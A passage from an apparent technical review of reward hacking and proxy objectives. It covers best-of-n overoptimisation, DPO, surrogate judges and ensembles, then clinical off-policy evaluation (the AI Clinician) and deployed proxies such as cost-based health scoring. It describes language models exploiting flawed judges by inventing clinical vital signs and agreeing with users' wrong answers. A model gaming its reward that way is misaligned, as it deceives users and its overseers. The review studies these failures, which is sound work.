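Suppose a reward model ranks responses correctly, except that the 5% it scores highest are worthless. Every other response has a value equal to its percentile, from 0 to 0.95. A response chosen at random has an average value of 0.45. Choosing the highest-scoring of n responses (best-of-n) raises the average to 0.62 at n = 4 but lowers it to 0.07 at n = 50, because at least one of the fifty responses is very likely to fall in the top 5%.

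*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes *hedging*, which means choosing less aggressively when high scores may be wrong. Its *soft best-of-n* method picks each candidate with a probability proportional to e^(λ × score). The choice is random when λ is 0 and approaches ordinary best-of-n as λ grows. The paper also proposes *best-of-Poisson*, which draws n at random around a chosen average. If scores are uniformly distributed, the KL divergence of best-of-Poisson is within 0.007 of the lowest possible for the same average specified reward. It can thus approximate a range of KL-penalised policies without training a new model for each penalty.

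The HedgeTune algorithm uses responses scored on both the specified and the intended reward to find the setting at which the average intended reward stops rising. It relies on a theorem that this average changes direction at most once as selection becomes stronger. The theorem is stated for any bounded intended reward, which is too broad. Suppose the intended reward is 1 for responses below the 70th percentile of the specified reward and between the 99th and 99.999th, and 0 for the rest. If the response with the highest specified reward is chosen from n samples, the average intended reward falls from 0.71 at n = 1 to 0.12 at n = 10, rises to 0.99 at n = 1,000 and falls almost to 0 at n = 1,000,000. The average has a single peak if the mean intended reward of responses with the same specified reward rises and then falls as the specified reward increases.

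Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and reversed the relationship between the two rewards among the highest-scoring ones. When they did this for the top 5%, soft best-of-n with the best λ achieved about 10% more intended reward than ordinary best-of-n, starting at n of about 50. They also trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, some with a quarter of the labels wrong. Hedging again reached the peak intended reward in runs where that reward rose and then fell. When a reward model's scores conflicted with the gold model's throughout, it was best not to select at all.

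HedgeTune especially needs intended scores for high-scoring responses. A random sample of 100 responses has only about five in the top 5%, too few to choose reliably between n = 50 and n = 500.

Adding random noise to each score before taking the highest also softens selection. Jain, Bhattad and Ray Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, use this method to protect annotators' privacy, and show that with a suitable kind of noise it is equivalent to soft best-of-n. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the reward model on the starting policy's responses, and C the coverage coefficient of the policy they want to match. If the errors are normally distributed, the noise scale that minimises their regret bound is ε/√C, or about 0.25 when ε is 0.35 and C is 2. They also cite a proof that no method of sampling and scoring can guarantee a regret below ε√C/4, or about 0.12 in this case. Setting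 the noise correctly requires an estimate of ε, which requires some measurement of the intended reward.

### Training directly on fixed comparisons

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that DPO can overoptimise even though it has no separate reward model. They used GPT-4's preferences between the trained model's responses and those in the dataset as a stand-in for the intended reward. The models' win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, much as in two-stage training.

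Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the data don't favour the logarithmic form over it. Correcting for response length changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not remove overoptimisation, and may have made it worse. Length therefore doesn't fully explain overoptimisation, although smaller models and those with tighter KL limits relied on length more.

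The DPO loss depends only on logged responses, which suggests one way this could happen. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 20%, the rejected one 20%, and all others 60%. Training changes these to 10%, 0.1% and 89.9%. With β at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.49, because the rejected response has lost far more probability than the chosen one. But the model is now half as likely to give the chosen response, and about 90% of its output consists of responses that nobody compared and whose quality doesn't affect the loss.

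### What fresh samples add

Reinforcement learning would generate these other responses and score them. If the reward model scored them correctly, training would make the bad ones less likely without any new human judgements. Generating responses also lets the algorithm estimate the KL penalty on the policy's current responses, which it cannot do from the logged pairs alone. Both advantages come from old preference data, so they can help only as far as the reward model generalises correctly.

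Fresh labels extend coverage, because people judge responses that the policy has become more likely to produce. They also let designers choose each comparison after seeing the last result, which can make each judgement more informative. In Aouad and colleagues' model, the proof that a good result is achievable relies on comparing every pair in a fixed set, so 300,000 comparisons cover only 774 responses. If annotators never make mistakes and every response suits every prompt, the designers could instead compare each winner with a new response. The same number of comparisons would then find the best of 300,001 responses, which is worth about 4.6 standard deviations above average, compared with 3.2 for the best of 774.

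An experiment that gives the online method fresh responses, new labels and more computation cannot show which of these helped. To test coverage, researchers need to keep the number of labels fixed and change only which responses are labelled.

### Choosing which responses to label

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, ran this kind of test. The designers have a cheap judge, usually a language model, and can afford a few expert labels, which they use to correct the judge before optimising against the corrected version. They usually label ordinary outputs of the starting model, which may almost never include the outputs that the judge overrates.

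Let h be the intended reward, r the corrected judge, ρ the distribution from which the designers draw outputs to label, and η the strength of optimisation (the inverse of the earlier β). If training exactly solves the KL-penalised problem, then

regret ≤ (η/2) × coverage factor × variance of (h − r) under ρ.

Here regret includes the KL penalty. The *coverage factor* depends on all the policies that result from optimising blends of r and h, from pure r to pure h. It is the largest ratio between the probability that one of these policies produces an output and the probability that ρ produces it. If the starting model produces an output one time in a thousand and an optimised policy produces it half the time, the ratio is 500 when the labels come from the starting model. Drawing half the labels from the starting model and half from the optimised policy would reduce it to about 2.

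The designers can't calculate the factor exactly, because they don't know h. *Envelope sampling* assumes that h and r both lie within a certain distance of the original judge. For each output, it finds the highest probability that optimising any reward in this range would give it, then draws outputs in proportion to these maximums. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that this minimises the worst-case coverage factor over the range. They acknowledge that designers usually can't verify the assumption about distance.

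In practice, the method starts with a model optimised against the original judge and gives extra weight to its less probable outputs. The reweighting may matter little for long texts, because every complete text has a minute probability and the formula then gives nearly all texts the same weight unless the assumed range of errors is very large. Most of the benefit may come from labelling an optimised model's outputs, though the researchers report that the reweighting was necessary when the judge overrated several kinds of output by different amounts.

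In the first experiment, a 4-billion-parameter language model wrote clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. A larger model judged how complete the notes were, and its scoring rules rewarded vital signs, even invented ones. GPT-5.6 Terra provided the reference labels. Another model used eight labelled notes to rewrite the judge's rules, and the researchers then trained the note-writing model with DPO. The table gives averages over three training runs after 128 updates.

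| Note-writing model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Reference quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Judge corrected with ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Judge corrected with envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

A sample of eight ordinary notes has only about a 12% chance of including one with three or more invented vital signs, so the usual method's failure is unsurprising. Envelope sampling prevented the damage but improved quality by only 0.007 over the untrained model. The same reference model supplied the labels and measured the result, and no physician reviewed the notes.

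The second experiment isolates coverage better. A model answered trivia questions after the user stated a wrong answer, and it could give only that answer or the correct one. Optimising against a judge that rewarded agreement with the user raised the model's error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. The error rate was still above 33% after 256 labels on ordinary answers, while 256 envelope labels reduced it to 2.1%.

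Some of this difference arose because ordinary sampling kept drawing the same correct answers. But with 58 distinct labels each, the error rate was still 36.9% for ordinary sampling and 19.4% for envelope sampling, so it also mattered which answers were labelled. Collecting all 116 possible labels took about 450 draws with envelope sampling and more than 14,000 with ordinary sampling. This setup favours envelope sampling because each label corrected the judge on only one answer. A judge that could learn a general rule against flattery might have needed far fewer labels.

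Designers with a fixed archive of labels cannot apply the method, because experts have to label the optimised model's outputs. These designers could use the theory to check whether their archive covers those outputs.

### What reward-model ensembles can correct

Designers who cannot collect new labels might train several reward models and average their scores, or penalise responses on which the models disagree. Each model's error has a part that all the models share and a part of its own. If the variance of the shared part is 0.5 and that of each model's own part is 1, a single model's error has a variance of 1.5. Averaging three models reduces this to 0.83, but averaging more models cannot reduce it below 0.5.

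Disagreement between the models reveals only their own errors. In the four-action example, every model trained on the specified rewards would learn that C is worth 1.0, so the ensemble would agree on the wrong answer. Models trained on the same preference data likewise learn the annotators' mistakes. They may disagree about responses unlike any in the data, so penalising disagreement helps where the data lacks coverage. However, models that start from the same pretrained network may extend a misleading pattern in the same way.

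In *Helping or Herding?* (2024), which Dandapanthula and colleagues cite, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues conclude that reward model ensembles mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

### Reward models that read the policy's internal states

A fixed reward model may become less accurate as the policy changes. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) let the reward model adapt without new human labels. Their method, R2M, gives the reward model both the text and the policy's last-layer hidden states, which are the policy's internal numerical representation of the prompt and response.

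After each policy update, R2M pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt as a new comparison. It trains a small part of the reward model on these pairs, with the higher-scoring response labelled as the better one, and adds a term that spreads the scores further apart. The rest of the reward model stays fixed, so the training takes little compute.

The table shows win rates for LLaMA3-8B with RLOO, a policy-gradient method. The benchmark is AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares responses. The last column corrects for length.

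| Training | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.6% | 22.9% |
| Fixed reward model | 30.2% | 28.4% |
| Reward model first trained further on preference data | 32.2% | 30.5% |
| Scoring layer updated on its own rankings | 31.8% | 31.0% |
| R2M with noise in place of hidden states | 26.4% | 25.4% |
| R2M | 38.2% | 34.5% |

Updating the reward model on its own rankings helped slightly, and adding the hidden states helped much more. Replacing the hidden states with noise gave worse results than a fixed reward model, so the extra parameters alone do not explain the gain. On a summarisation task, R2M raised the win rate from 75.3% to 81.6%.

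The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the preferences, also rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with one policy and 78.6% with another. The policy's hidden states evidently contain information about these preferences that the original reward model did not use. But R2M trains on its own rankings, so if the reward model ranks a misleading response first, the update strengthens the mistake. Held-out comparisons from a similar source may not reveal the mistake, as the control experiments on misleading cues showed. Huang and colleagues report that R2M moved the policy further from its starting point and still produced better results, but they do not report how much further the policy could move before the results got worse.

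### Does caution offline make reward hacking worse online?

Developers sometimes train a model offline first and then continue online against a learned reward. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim in *Pessimism's Paradox* that greater caution in the offline stage gives the online stage a less safe starting point, although one would expect a safer one.

One experiment used a 14-billion-parameter model trained by DPO, with β at 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379. A higher β keeps the model closer to its reference. Each version was then trained online on school mathematics problems. The specified reward was the average score of three small reward models, and the intended reward was the accuracy of the final answer. Cumulative damage rose with β, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8. The proposed explanation is that a high β makes the model's output less varied, the output then moves into regions where the reward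 models are uncertain, and training exploits that uncertainty.

The statistics cannot support the claimed relationship between β and damage. The paper reports a perfect rank correlation with p below 0.05, but it tests only three values of β. Three results have six possible orders, so a perfect increase would arise by chance one time in six, and a perfect order in either direction one time in three. The paper reports no repeat runs to show how much the damage varies at the same β. It also derives a recommended β of 1.082 from a curve with three free parameters fitted to the three results. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that such a fit is exact by construction.

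The comparison also changes two things at once. The online stage has its own penalty for departing from the offline model, and the formula for the penalty's weight includes the same β. The most cautious model therefore had a different starting point from the least cautious one and a multiplier 7.7 times as large in that formula.

The measurements don't fit the proposed explanation either. Entropy, which measures how varied the output is, was between 0.81 and 0.82 for all three models before online training, and rose slightly for the most cautious model during it. The paper states that entropy falls as β rises, but its proof implies that entropy rises with β. The outputs of the more cautious models were also closer to the reward models' training data, at a distance of 0.163 for the highest β and about 0.175 for the lowest. Disagreement among the reward models rose from 1.80 to 2.09, but that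 alone does not establish the cause.

The most serious problem is the measure of damage. Sahoo and colleagues divide the specified and intended scores by their starting values, subtract the intended result from the specified one, and add up only the positive differences. Yet the difference was usually negative, meaning that accuracy had risen proportionally more than the specified reward. They wrongly interpret this as the specified reward overestimating performance.

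Dividing by the starting value is also arbitrary for a learned reward, because comparisons determine only the differences between scores. If a score rises from 0.1 to 1.1, the increase is ten times the starting value. Adding 1 to every score changes no preference, but it makes the same increase only about 0.9 times the starting value.

With the lowest β, the difference reached about −3 million. This would happen if measured accuracy started at zero, because the formula would then divide by about 0.0000001. Any later evaluation with a correct answer would produce a huge negative difference, which the total excludes. The formula could give the least cautious model the lowest damage even if that model exploited the reward as much as the others. The paper's results table omits the raw accuracies, which could show whether accuracy started at zero.

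More caution offline might still make later reward hacking worse in some cases. To test this, researchers would need several runs at each β, the same online penalty for every model, and accuracy measured directly at equal specified reward.

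## Retrospective studies on logged records

A hospital needs some idea of how a new treatment policy would perform before using it. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates a policy's return from records collected under a different policy.

### Reweighting old records

Importance sampling, the basis of many such methods, gives each recorded patient a weight. The weight is high if the new policy would have been much more likely than the doctors to make the same decisions. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, write the estimate for N patients as

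V̂ = (1/N) Σ wₙRₙ, where wₙ = Π π_new(aₜ|sₜ) / π_log(aₜ|sₜ).

Rₙ is the patient's total reward, and the product runs over the decisions in that patient's record.

Suppose doctors make two decisions about a drug for each patient and give it 10% of the time at each decision, while the new policy would give it 90% of the time. A log of 1,000 patients might look like this:

| Recorded treatment | Patients | Survivors | Weight of each patient | Share of total weight |
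|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug both times | 10 | 8 | 81 | 81% |
| Drug once | 180 | 126 | 1 | 18% |
| No drug | 810 | 567 | 0.012 | 1% |

The estimated survival rate under the new policy is 78%. If two more of the first ten patients had died, it would be 62%. The *effective sample size*, (Σw)² / Σw², is about 15, so this estimate is roughly as precise as one from 15 patients treated under the new policy. The effective sample size is the number of records divided by the coverage coefficient from the first section, and that coefficient is 66 here. With a third decision of the same kind, the effective sample size would fall to about 2.

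The estimate can even be an impossible number. If the log happened to contain 12 patients who received the drug both times, and all of them survived, the estimated survival rate would be 110%. *Weighted importance sampling* divides by the total weight instead of N, which lowers the estimate to 95%. This reduces variance but introduces some bias.

Another approach, the *direct method*, fits a model of how patients respond to treatment and calculates the new policy's return from it. *Doubly robust* estimation combines the two. For a single decision, the estimate is

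V̂ = (1/N) Σ [v̂(sₙ) + wₙ(Rₙ − q̂(sₙ, aₙ))],

where v̂ is the outcome the model predicts under the new policy and q̂ is the outcome it predicts for the treatment the patient actually received. The weights now apply only to the model's errors. In the lucky log, a model that predicts 70% survival for everyone would give an estimate of 99% (treating each pair of decisions as one action). Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2025), in *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the result is unbiased if either the model or the weights are accurate. They also point out that choosing the policy with the highest estimate leads to overoptimism even when each estimate is unbiased, for the same reason that the hospital in the section on pessimism picked a lucky drug.

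All these methods estimate the reward recorded in the log. In the four-action example, each record of action C gets a weight of 100, and the importance sampling estimate for a policy that always takes C is exactly 1.0. This is the correct specified reward, but it does not show that C's intended reward is 0, however large the log is. Researchers can apply the same weights to any other recorded outcome, so they can detect the problem if someone measured the intended reward for even a few cases involving C.

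### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a severe infection that damages organs. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels, but they disagree about how much of each to give. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, trained a policy to choose the doses from records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital.

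"The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care" (Komorowski et al., 2018) divided each patient's record into four-hour blocks and used 48 variables to sort the blocks into 750 states. Five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor made 25 possible actions. The reward was 100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with no intermediate rewards. To keep the policy close to normal practice, the researchers excluded transitions that occurred fewer than five times. They built 500 versions of the policy from different groupings of the data, chose the one with the best lower confidence bound on held-out patients, and tested it on 79,073 admissions from other American hospitals.

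The policy recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while the doctors used them 17% of the time. Its estimated value under weighted importance sampling was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

The estimate is hard to believe when converted into deaths. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99 and a typical stay of 14 blocks, a value of 56.9 corresponds to a mortality of about 17%, close to the 16.4% recorded in the test hospitals, and a value of 84.5 corresponds to about 2%. The estimate therefore implies that adjusting the doses of two existing treatments would have prevented roughly nine deaths in ten. Yet according to the same paper, all attempts to develop new sepsis treatments over the previous 10 to 15 years had failed to reduce mortality.

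The test records also lacked 90-day survival, so the researchers used deaths in hospital instead. In the Boston data, 11.3% of patients died in hospital and 18.9% within 90 days. The substitute therefore misses about two fifths of the deaths that the original reward counts.

### Few matching patients

Gottesman and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote the AI Clinician paper, had already examined similar policies on the same Boston database. Of 3,855 test patients, only 25 on average had a non-zero weight under the learned policy. They call this number the effective sample size, but the formula above would give a smaller number. These patients' stays were also unusually short, averaging 3.7 blocks instead of 13. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

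The AI Clinician's evaluation avoided zero weights by assuming that the policy would follow its own recommendation 99% of the time. This keeps every patient in the calculation, but if the remaining 1% is spread evenly over the other 24 actions, a single disagreement with the doctors makes the numerator of a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than agreement would.

*Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), a reply to critics, reports that doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. That is reassuring about single decisions, but the evaluation depends on whole sequences. If doctors took the recommended action half the time, only one patient in 16,384 would be treated as recommended for 14 decisions in a row.

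*Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) reports that in most of the 500 versions, a policy of giving nobody any drugs scored higher than the doctors. To see how this can happen, suppose 600 of 1,000 patients have mild sepsis and get no drugs, and 95% of them survive. The other 400 have severe sepsis and all get drugs, and 60% of them survive. The doctors' overall survival rate is 81%. Weighted importance sampling estimates a 95% survival rate for never giving drugs, because it counts only the patients who got none, and they all had mild sepsis.

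Komorowski and colleagues accept this explanation for the no-drug policy but deny that it applies to their own, which uses more vasopressors than the doctors do. Their reply shows that the AI Clinician does not simply withhold treatment, but it doesn't answer Jeter and colleagues' broader point that any policy can look better by disagreeing with the doctors about patients who went on to die, since those deaths then barely count in the evaluation. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) avoids statistical off-policy evaluation for sepsis partly for this reason.

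### Severity, clustering and time steps

The lower mortality of patients whose doses matched the recommendations is also weak evidence. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses, and found a U-shaped curve with the lowest mortality where the gap was zero. But random recommendations and a policy of never treating produced the same curve. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, and most of the dose levels the policies could recommend were close to zero on the scale of the plot. Any policy that mostly recommends small doses will therefore appear to match the doses given to patients who survive.

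Severity of illness can also distort the learned policy. Gottesman and colleagues found that their policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the log had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm selected an option that doctors had rarely tried.

The recommendations also depended on seemingly minor choices. When Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients into 100 states and repeated the grouping from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the first one on only 26% of treatments, and with 200 states on 14%. The AI Clinician's advantage over doctors also depended on the grouping. When its developers estimated the doctors' policy from 500 different groupings, the lower bound for the AI exceeded the upper bound for the doctors only 66.4% of the time.

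Jeter and colleagues object to the four-hour blocks. Within one block, a patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover after a vasopressor, so the data show a normal average pressure alongside the drug. An algorithm could learn to recommend vasopressors for patients with normal blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues concede that four hours is coarse. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* later used a simulated trial to show that policies trained on regular time steps can adapt poorly to decisions made at irregular intervals, and that standard evaluation on similarly processed records cannot detect this problem.

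Some of the criticism of the AI Clinician goes too far. Jeter and colleagues trained their own version on 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments, and showed that it would have left one patient's low blood pressure untreated for hours. As Komorowski and colleagues replied, one patient's case under a different model is little evidence about the original. Both groups agree that the AI Clinician was not ready for use on patients.

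### Newer studies and prospective tests

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, studied a narrower decision: when to add a second vasopressor, vasopressin, for patients already receiving norepinephrine. They learned a rule from 3,608 patients in California, using one-hour steps, and tested it on 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals. Under the rule, 87% of these patients would have received vasopressin, whereas 31% actually did. Where doctors' decisions agreed with the rule, the adjusted odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower.

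The researchers looked for signs of unrecorded causes, for example by testing whether the rule also "predicted" an outcome it could not affect. Such checks can detect only some problems. By a standard formula, an unrecorded factor could explain the whole difference if it were associated with both agreement and survival by a risk ratio of about 1.5 to 1.8. *ABC'S of AI* notes that the benefit is larger than randomised trials suggest. In those trials, vasopressin and similar drugs reduced the risk of death by an estimated 5%, with a confidence interval from a 13% reduction to a 4% increase.

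The reward is another reason for caution, because it combined hospital mortality with blood pressure, lactate, organ function and the dose of norepinephrine. Vasopressin raises blood pressure and lets doctors reduce norepinephrine, so giving it can raise the reward without preventing any deaths. The estimated gain in total reward is therefore not evidence of longer survival, although the lower mortality is separate evidence in the rule's favour.

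*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of 129,000 stroke patients, found that severity can affect an evaluation through the reward as well as through the choice of treatment. Part of the difference in outcomes reflected how ill patients were at the start, which made the learned policy look better. When the study used a model to subtract the part of the outcome that severity predicted, an apparent relationship across hospitals disappeared. The effective sample size for the policy trained on the adjusted reward was 2.5% of the records.

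Other researchers try to make policies easier to evaluate. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) presents a language-model policy that balances estimated value against staying close to the records. The policy's action probabilities have an exact formula, which removes one source of error in the weights, but researchers still have to estimate how likely the doctors were to choose each action.

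Prospective tests remain rare. Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, say that most studies concentrate on developing models. Imperial College London's protocol, *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system*, describes running the AI Clinician in real time in four British intensive care units. This observational study aims to confirm that the software works reliably, so it would not show whether patients benefit. MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2* lists the study as not yet recruiting.

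A randomised trial has tested the general direction of the AI Clinician's advice. Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,000 emergency patients with septic shock to either less fluid and earlier vasopressors or more fluid and later vasopressors. Over 90 days, the median patient in each group spent 76 days alive and out of hospital, with a confidence interval for the difference of −2.7 to 2.7 days. The trial did not test the AI Clinician itself, which adjusts doses to each patient in intensive care, but the result does not support the idea that giving most patients less fluid and earlier vasopressors would greatly improve their outcomes.

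*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes a randomised trial that compares starting vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.1 or 0.4 µg/kg/min. The median norepinephrine dose at the start of vasopressin was 0.20 under Kalimouttou and colleagues' learned rule and 0.37 under doctors' decisions. The trial should help to settle whether starting earlier is better, although it tests fixed thresholds instead of the learned rule.

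### Outcomes recorded only for some decisions

Sometimes the decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome. For example, a court learns whether a defendant would come back for a hearing only if the judge releases them before trial. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) call this the selective labels problem.

Judges see things that the records omit, such as a defendant's manner in court or a relative who offers to help. If they use this information well, the defendants they jail are riskier than released defendants with similar records. A researcher who assumes that the two groups would have behaved alike will then underestimate the risk of an algorithm that would release the jailed defendants.

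Differences between judges can help make up for the missing outcomes of jailed defendants. Suppose the court assigns cases at random, so that each judge sees similar defendants. Out of 100 defendants, a lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 fail to appear. A stricter judge releases 70 out of 100, of whom 12 fail to appear. To test an algorithm at the stricter judge's release rate, researchers start with the 90 people the lenient judge released and let the algorithm choose 20 of them to jail. If 9 of those 20 failed to appear, then 9 failures remain among the other 70, compared with the stricter judge's 12. Lakkaraju and colleagues call this method *contraction*. Researchers don't have to guess any missing outcomes, because the lenient judge released all 90 people from whom the algorithm chose.

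Contraction cannot evaluate releasing people whom even the lenient judge jailed. These people resemble action D in the four-action example. The method also works only if cases were actually assigned to judges at random and the lenient judge handled enough of them.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) applied an algorithm to records from New York City. It estimated that the algorithm could reduce crime, mainly failures to appear in court, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. These figures rely partly on estimated outcomes for people the judges had jailed.

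Kleinberg and colleagues also considered whether judges might have goals that the algorithm's target leaves out, such as preventing violent crime or treating racial groups fairly. If so, an algorithm could predict failures to appear better than the judges do and still make worse decisions. They checked several other kinds of crime as well as racial disparities, and found that the algorithm could still improve on the judges. They could only check for goals that could be measured from the records.

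### Short-term measures of long-term outcomes

Jeter and colleagues criticise the AI Clinician for rewarding only survival and ignoring blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues reply that improving short-term measures can leave patients worse off in the long run. Survival is a sparse reward, which makes the estimates noisy. Blood pressure provides feedback every hour, but it may be the wrong thing to maximise. (Using health-care cost as a measure of medical need carries a similar risk.)

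A *surrogate* is a short-term measure that stands in for a later outcome. *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) gives a demanding condition for a valid one: among patients with the same surrogate value, the treatment they received must provide no further information about the outcome. Correlation between the surrogate and the outcome is not enough. To predict a new treatment's effect from old records, researchers must also assume that the relationship between the surrogate and the outcome will stay the same under the new treatment.

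Suppose a drug helps more patients to reach a target blood pressure but also damages their kidneys:

| | Patients who reach the target | Survival if they reach it | Survival if they do not | Overall survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 50% | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Drug, as predicted from blood pressure | 80% | 80% | 60% | 76% |
| Drug, actual result | 80% | 72% | 52% | 68% |

Blood pressure predicts survival well in every row, yet the drug improves blood pressure and lowers survival. A policy trained to reach the target would give the drug to everyone. Off-policy evaluation with blood pressure as the reward would give that policy a high score.

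A randomised experiment that records both measures can expose the error by comparing the predicted survival of 76% with the actual 68%. The comparison within each column is less reliable. Patients who reach the target only because of the drug may be sicker than those who reach it without help, so lower survival at the same blood pressure does not by itself prove the drug is harmful. The overall comparison between randomly assigned groups doesn't have this problem.

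Testing the link between blood pressure and survival takes many patients. For an 80% chance of detecting the change in blood pressure in this example, an experiment would need about 40 patients per group. For the same chance of detecting the two-point fall in survival, it would need about 8,400 per group.

In Peake and colleagues' sepsis trial, fluid in the lungs, a complication of too much intravenous fluid, affected 0.6% of patients who received less fluid and 5.0% of the others. A reward based on avoiding this complication would strongly favour less fluid, but the patients who received less did not spend more days alive and out of hospital.

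In another case, the surrogate initially favoured the treatment with the higher death rate. Komorowski and colleagues cite a trial from 2000 in which patients on ventilators received either normal or smaller breaths. Patients given smaller breaths initially had worse oxygen levels, but 31% of them died, compared with 40% of the others. An algorithm rewarded for oxygen levels would have chosen the normal breaths.

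One experiment tests the link between the surrogate and the outcome only for the treatments it compares, since another drug might raise blood pressure without harming the kidneys. With records from many experiments, researchers can check whether the treatments that improved the surrogate most also improved the outcome most. But a policy optimised for the surrogate may raise it in a way that none of the earlier treatments did, so its designers still need to measure the long-term outcome for some of the people it treats.

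## Reports from deployed systems

Operators of a deployed system don't have to estimate its effects by reweighting old records, but they still have to measure the intended outcome. They often don't, because they chose the specified objective for its convenience. Most of the systems below predict or rank instead of planning a sequence of actions, but they still optimise a target that was available in historical records, and the resulting decisions affect people.

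### Health-care cost as a measure of need

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to help choose who gets them. The intended objective is to enrol the patients who would benefit most, and health systems assume that these are the sickest. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines software that instead predicts how much each patient's care will cost over the next year. Its developers trained it on past insurance claims, which list diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs, and left out race. By industry estimates, health systems apply software of this kind to about 200 million people a year.

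Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, costs and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients at or above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. At that percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

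The software predicted costs accurately. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that Black patients had more difficulty getting care, trusted it less, or that doctors treated them differently. An accurate forecast of cost therefore underestimates how ill they are, and testing the software only on its cost predictions would have revealed little wrong.

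To see how much the target mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the outcome each one predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Outcome predicted | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
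| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the selected group, to 26.7%, and the group still accounted for a large share of costs. The paper's better-known estimate is that removing the bias would raise the proportion from 17.7% to 46.5%. That estimate comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Sick White patients below the threshold could not gain places in the simulation, so 26.7% is a better guide to the effect of changing the target.

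Doctors also helped decide who enrolled, but they did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected from choosing at random among patients with similar scores. The difference was not statistically significant in the paper's test.

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. A new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The test used only records, and the paper doesn't show that any patient's care changed. In 2019 the manufacturer and the researchers were still working on a version for general use. The number of chronic conditions is also only a stand-in for how much a patient would gain from the programme.

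### Ranking posts by engagement

Social-media companies record what people click on and reply to, but rarely ask whether people were glad to have seen a post. In April 2023 Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether this ranking gave users what they said they wanted.

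In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the platform's algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

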